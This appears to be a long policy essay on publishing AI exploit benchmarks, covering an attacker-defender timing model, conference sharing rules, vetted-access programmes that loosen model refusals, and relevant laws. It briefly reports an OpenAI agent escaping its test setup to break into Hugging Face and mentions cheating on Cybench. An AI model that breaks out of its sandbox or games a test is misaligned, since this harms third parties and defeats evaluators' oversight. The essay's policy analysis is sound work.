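Each week, a step has a fixed chance κ of success that depends on the AI model, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the chances are 0.31 for discovery and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs on average 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10. The table applies this sum to three of the models and to a head start, but leaves out attackers who wait for the patch.

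| Who has which model | Average weeks to an exploit | Average weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows because it has fewer steps to complete. Giving defenders the model first puts them ahead. In the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders about as well off as before. The company does best by giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, which brings the frequency back down to 0.27.

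The 24-week figure deserves little weight. It depends on the company's cost of delay, which the team had to choose, and the best window falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. The chances of success are also estimates, which the team got by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and judge from benchmark scores and other evidence. When the team varied these estimates, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But the five simulated experts are likely to share the model's mistakes, so the true uncertainty is wider.

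The panel also thought that defensive steps succeed more often than offensive ones with every model. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, which shares two researchers with this model, later found that attack scores were higher than repair scores in most of its comparisons. Those results make the panel's view of defenders look optimistic, though they don't contradict it directly because the scores cover whole tasks rather than individual steps.

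Some of the model's simplifications are deliberate. Defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes them look more capable than they are, and attackers care only about doing damage, which makes attacks more frequent than they would be if attackers also weighed the downsides. A less obvious problem is that the team took 63 days, an industry average for fixing a flaw, as the time until *everyone* has the patch. In the model, users install it at a steady rate over those 63 days, so the average user takes only about 32. Real users are slower, and some never update.

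For the image library, the model is most useful for showing that early access to a task helps defenders mainly while they still have a patch to write or test. Once the patch has shipped, users still have to install it, and in the model AI doesn't speed that up. Giving a few defenders the task early would then achieve little, but delaying its release to everyone would let more people install the fix. At the model's rate, about half of users would still be exposed after 30 days.

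The model's results also partly support the view that packages for patched flaws matter little. Skill at working back from a patch had the least effect of all the abilities the team varied, because an attacker who lacked it could usually find the flaw independently. The model doesn't include attackers who can't find flaws without help, and the result may not hold for them.

### Measuring the difference directly

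These studies don't measure how much a published package helps a human attacker, or whether flaws in public benchmarks attract more attacks than similar flaws outside them. Those two measurements would settle most of the argument. KEX-bench and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* measure what agents do alone. People might gain more from a package than agents do because they can learn from it, or less because they take longer to set it up.

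It would be difficult to tell from real attacks whether publishing tasks helps attackers, because so few flaws are attacked. Suppose a researcher matched CyberGym's 1,507 flaws with 1,507 similar ones that appear in no benchmark, and that attackers normally use 1.3% of such flaws, as in VulnCheck's data. Attackers would then use about 20 flaws in the comparison group. The study would have roughly a 73% chance of detecting the effect if publication doubled that rate, but about an 11% chance if it raised the rate by a quarter. The real chances would be lower, because catalogues of attacks usually identify flaws by CVE number, and fewer than 4% of the flaws in ARVO, CyberGym's main source, have one.

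An experiment with people would need far fewer cases. Researchers could give every participant the same public record and AI model, and also give a randomly chosen half the task package. Each person would try to exploit one old flaw on an isolated computer. If the package helped people as much as the PoC helped KEX-bench's best agent, about 30 participants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a smaller effect would take more people, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improved.

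## Meeting the rules of conferences, AI companies and governments

Nobody needs a licence to publish an exploitation benchmark. But most teams also want a conference to accept their paper and an AI company to let its model attempt the tasks, and either can refuse. Governments have stronger powers, though most of their vulnerability rules apply to companies that sell software.

### Conference rules

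USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, has the most detailed rules. For the August 2027 meeting, every paper must include an "Open Science" appendix that lists the code, data and other material reviewers need, and explains why anything is missing. Once USENIX accepts a paper, its authors must publish whatever material they can, and a committee checks that they have. USENIX lists licence restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied among the reasons for withholding material. Even then, it asks authors to show the material to reviewers in confidence if at all possible. This suits a reference exploit well, because reviewers can use it to confirm that the task is solvable, and attackers don't get access to it.

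USENIX required an ethics appendix for its 2026 meeting, but the appendix is now only "strongly encouraged". Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical discussion, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. A collection of working attacks probably carries such risks, so leaving out the appendix would be unwise.

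The 2026 ethics guidelines, which USENIX still recommends, come close to requiring disclosure. USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can show that waiting is better for users. It may reject a paper if its authors hadn't reported a flaw before submission and had no convincing reason. Authors also have to state whom they told and what happened. The flaw doesn't have to be fixed before submission, so a team like CyberGym's, with 34 zero-days and 10 patches, could comply by reporting all 34.

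Under the same guidelines, authors should not rely on what earlier studies did, because the balance of harm and benefit can change. Citing Cybench and BountyBench as precedents, as the MobileCyBench paper does, would therefore do little to justify a study at USENIX.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for benchmarks and pushes harder for openness. In 2026, it required papers whose main contribution was a benchmark or test environment to include the code at submission, in a form that reviewers could run without asking the authors for it. The code had to be public by the deadline for the final paper. The organisers can reject a paper without review if reviewers can't get the code.

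Authors can keep a private set of test tasks, but NeurIPS (2026) expects the public part to be the paper's main contribution. It allows restricted access to a dataset only when this is necessary for the public good, and gives sensitive medical data as the example. An established system for checking applicants must already exist, and it must be fast, open to much of the public and likely to last for many years, so a promise to answer emails from people who seem trustworthy wouldn't be enough. Medical researchers can use PhysioNet, but exploit researchers would have to find or build a similar system.

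ICML and ICLR, two other large machine-learning conferences, have asked for less. In 2025, when it published CVE-Bench, ICML required a short statement on the work's broader impact and encouraged authors to share code. In 2026, when it published CyberGym, ICLR encouraged statements on ethics and reproducibility but required neither.

### Sharing and withholding

The demand for publication is less of a problem than it looks for flaws that already have patches, because conferences take months to review papers. Suppose the image library's maintainer ships a patch on 20 December 2026 and the benchmark's makers submit to the next USENIX deadline. Reviewers would get the files by 29 January, 40 days after the patch. USENIX would announce its decision on 6 May, 137 days after the patch, and would expect the files to be public only then. That is well beyond the three months CyberGym's makers waited.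 At NeurIPS in 2026, 141 days passed between the submission deadline and the decisions.

For papers accepted in its earlier 2027 round, USENIX also offers an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August, nearly seven months after the final papers are due. The delay could help when a fix is slow to reach users. None of these measures help if researchers post everything online before a conference has looked at it, as they often do in security and machine learning.

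The conflict is sharper for flaws that nobody has fixed and for material that a patch doesn't make safe, such as an agent that can attack many programs. USENIX lets authors argue for withholding both, while the NeurIPS rules have no security exception for code, so a team with a lot to withhold would find USENIX easier.

The open-science appendix in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench preprint still contains only a conference template's instructions. Those instructions list "responsible disclosure concerns" as a possible reason for withholding material, but that phrase doesn't appear in USENIX's calls for 2026 or 2027. Much of the missing information appears elsewhere in the paper, which says that the code and test environments are public. The appendix would have been the natural place to explain why the release leaves out Mythos Preview's logs.

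Lee and Brumley's ethics appendix is complete. They state that the flaws already had patches and that the tests ran in isolated containers. They also confirmed "to the best of our ability" that the models had produced no new zero-days. The qualification is sensible, since it would be very hard to prove that hundreds of long runs had produced none.

The ExploitGym paper has an ethics statement but no open-science appendix. Wang and colleagues cite the public sources, the upstream patches and the companies' approval of the tests, and argue that defenders need to know how well agents can exploit flaws. They treat discussion of the wider conflict between attack and defence as "beyond the scope of our work". To meet the USENIX guidelines, the paper would also need to say who could be harmed by publication, which harms remain, and why the team decided to publish anyway. A preprint doesn't have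 to meet those guidelines, but these are the questions readers are most likely to have.

Conferences can enforce the sharing of research materials much more easily than responsible disclosure, because a committee can open a link and see whether the files are there. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* allowed the conference to reject a conditionally accepted paper if its authors didn't share their material. NeurIPS can remove a paper from its proceedings if a promised dataset never becomes public. Reviewers checking a disclosure mostly have to rely on what the authors tell them, since contacting dozens of maintainers would take too long and could reveal who wrote an anonymous paper.

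### Permission to use the models

Unless an AI company relaxes its filters for a benchmark team, the score may measure the filters instead of the model.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared the access levels on one published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. With Trusted Access, it wrote one but refused to use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, accepted both requests. OpenAI said this version was mainly more permissive and not much more capable, so a difference between their scores could come largely from which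 requests each one refuses.

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access, which has two levels, as part of a security product called Daybreak. Anthropic has three access levels. The table covers the levels most relevant to a benchmark team, as of about the start of December 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking reported flaws, reviewing code, testing patches | Standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
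| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Relaxed filters for defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Relaxed filters for offensive work |

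Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts exploit development under Red Team Access, which independent researchers can't apply for. The third level, Specialized Access, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

A university can apply as an organisation, but it may have trouble qualifying for Red Team Access. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' in-house attack teams, security testing firms and government teams, but a professor and four students building a benchmark don't fit any of these categories. If they applied as an in-house team, they could cite published research, but they would also need proof of the university's security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. Everyone would need background checks and devices controlled by the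 university.

Anthropic's standard approval covers work on an organisation's own code, independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. Exploiting old copies of other people's software for a benchmark isn't clearly any of these, so a team should ask Anthropic before it starts.

A team's location can also matter. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are reasonable for a model that can write exploits, but they mean that two equally careful teams in different countries may not be able to run the same test.

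### Repeating a result

ExploitGym's GPT-5.5 result is probably the easiest of its top scores to repeat, because OpenAI still lets approved individuals use that model with fewer refusals through Daybreak. But Wang and colleagues say the filters were switched off for them, while OpenAI says that Daybreak doesn't remove every safeguard, so a second team might get a lower score without making a mistake. If an individual researcher tested GPT-6.2 Astra instead, Daybreak Blue would leave the standard filters on, and these would probably block most of the tasks.

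Mythos Preview's result is harder to repeat. Anthropic's current programme starts with newer models, such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Existing members keep the access they had, but new applicants can't use the programme to check the 157 successes. They could test Mythos 5.2, but a different score wouldn't show whether the original result was right.

Models may still refuse tasks after a company approves access, because they also learn to refuse during training. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times with the filters off, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. A paper should report refusals separately from failed attacks, along with the exact model, the date and the level of access. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a later increase in successful attacks came from a better model or a more permissive setting.

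The companies can also limit or withdraw access, and Anthropic reserves the right to do so for activity that violates its policies. This gives a company some control over who can check claims about its models, even if it never uses that control to avoid criticism.

### Company staff as authors

Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to a note in the paper, the nine academics developed the benchmark and the experimental method, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models, and helped run some of the experiments. This division is sensible because the people with the most to gain from a high or low score didn't design the test.

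The separation was weaker in the Mythos Preview runs. The team conducted them with Anthropic, and the model received a file of instructions that the others didn't. For most models, AI judges from both OpenAI and Anthropic scored each exploit, and people settled any disagreements. Only Anthropic's judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs.

That probably didn't change the ranking. When experts checked the judges, Anthropic's judge had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used some other flaw. At the same rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which would still leave it far ahead of GPT-5.5, which had 120. The sample is small, though, and a second judge would have been an easy safeguard.

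Anthropic was less involved in ExploitBench. It supplied credits for using its models and gave access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement, but Lee and Brumley say it had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. They still needed its permission to test Mythos Preview.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its US counterpart within NIST, test AI models for their governments. Their publications affect how other teams work, but neither body approves other people's benchmarks.

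In June 2026, AISI released a guide to its engineering methods along with Inspect, its software for running tests, and more than 200 ready-made tests. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reports that independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already use them. The release makes it easier to rerun other people's cyber tests, but it didn't include any new ones.

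CAISI's account of cheating on Cybench shows other teams what to look for in their logs. But its advice to share solutions only on request fits poorly with the NeurIPS requirement that code be available without a request.

The US government is disclosing less in other work. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark to assess the most advanced models and a voluntary period of up to 30 days for testing them before release. As with any private task set, outsiders can't check the tasks or the scoring. *Policy Pulse* contrasts this secrecy with Britain's openness, which is a little unfair because publishing testing software reveals much less than publishing secret tasks would.

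### Which laws apply to researchers

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. All three reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

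The duty applies only when a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so an agent that exploits the image library in a test doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. If criminals later use the published exploit against phones, the phone maker has to report this once it finds out. The benchmark's makers don't have to, although Article 15 lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily. Volunteers who maintain the library outside any business generally aren't manufacturers under the Act, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties.

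While the EU was drafting the Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that governments would hold a list of unfixed flaws, which spies might steal or the governments themselves might use. Limiting the reporting duty to flaws already under attack reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because far more attackers could use those flaws if the list leaked.

China's 2021 *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* apply directly to researchers. Vendors have two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Article 9 bars anyone who finds a flaw from publishing it before the vendor has a fix, unless they consult the vendor and the authorities first. It also bars them from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's vendor.

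This could matter for widely used benchmarks such as CyberGym, which the China-based developers of Kimi and GLM use to test their models. If a test revealed a zero-day in a foreign project, the developer could tell that project but apparently not a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC or a co-author abroad. An American company could tell all three. Article 9 also bans publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. It is unclear how the authorities would apply this to a reference exploit made for research.

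Export controls depend on where the material goes. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries agree on a common list of sensitive goods, which has included tools for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software" since 2013. Researchers feared that this would stop them reporting flaws across borders. In 2017, the members exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, meaning communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix. Each country applies the list through its own law.

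Sending a PoC to a foreign maintainer fits that exemption. Publishing it falls outside the exemption, but the controls generally exclude material in the public domain. A private package sent to a few reviewers abroad might fit neither exception, so restricting access can raise a legal question that open publication avoids. The package may not be controlled at all, since the list covers tools that create or deliver intrusion software, not the intrusion software itself. An agent built to write exploits seems more likely to be covered, so its makers have more reason to ask a lawyer.

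Export controls can also interrupt a study. *Policy Pulse* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to suspend access to both models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer. The stated reason was a way of prompting the model to read code and fix flaws in it. Anthropic said competing models could do this too. Access returned on 1 July, so any team partway through its runs would have lost nearly three weeks.

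### Protection for good-faith research

Laws against hacking mostly concern other people's computers. A benchmark that runs open-source software on the team's own machines is unlikely to break these laws, as long as the agent stays on those machines. If it gets out, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face, the team can't assume that research exemptions will apply.

Under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

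A separate exemption from US copyright law, granted for three years at a time, lets researchers get around digital locks to look for flaws. Petitions for the period from 2027 to 2030 were due on 24 August 2026. The exemption matters little for CyberGym or ExploitBench, because anyone can read the code they used. A team building a benchmark from commercial software might depend on it, and would still have to deal with the software's licence.

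Publishing an exploit may also create legal problems. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, asks countries to outlaw the distribution of attack tools when the person intends someone to use them for a crime. It does not target tools for authorised testing or protection. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, however, supplying a program can be an offence if the supplier only believes that someone is likely to use it for a crime. A benchmark's makers would find it hard to defend themselves if they published exploits after writing that criminals would probably use them.

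### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a waiting period between patching a vulnerability and using it in a public benchmark. CyberGym chose to wait three months, and ExploitGym chose not to wait. There is also no common standard for releasing exploits. USENIX might accept an exploit's danger as a reason to withhold it, while NeurIPS might expect it to be public if the benchmark can't run without it.

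The conference rules have another gap, which concerns zero-days found after a benchmark is published. If someone running the benchmark finds one in a program it includes, the benchmark's makers may want to take that task down until there is a fix. USENIX wants the files to stay public and gives no procedure for removing one temporarily. The conference rules also don't specify whether the person who found the flaw or the people who published the task must report it.

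The proposals so far address other parts of the problem. Happe and colleagues want a safety review for each agent, but don't suggest delaying the release of exploits. An amendment proposed in Congress in June would give the CVE programme a legal basis and a 15-member board, which could improve the records that benchmark makers use without affecting what they publish. Anthropic, objecting to the suspension of its models, said that governments should act through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Policy Pulse* criticised the government for using a power with no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. Neither said what the threshold should be, which is hard to decide because a model that can fix flaws can usually exploit them too.

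A conference could set a common waiting period without any new law. A three-month wait would be easy to check, but it would be too short for some phones and needlessly long for a browser that updates itself within days. The same wait would also apply to a bare description and a working exploit. A better start would be to require authors to report the date of each patch, the date its makers last confirmed that it worked, and an estimate of how many users had installed it. Reviewers could then judge whether the wait was long enough for the material the authors wanted to release. The estimate would often be rough, and authors eager to publish would have a reason to inflate it.
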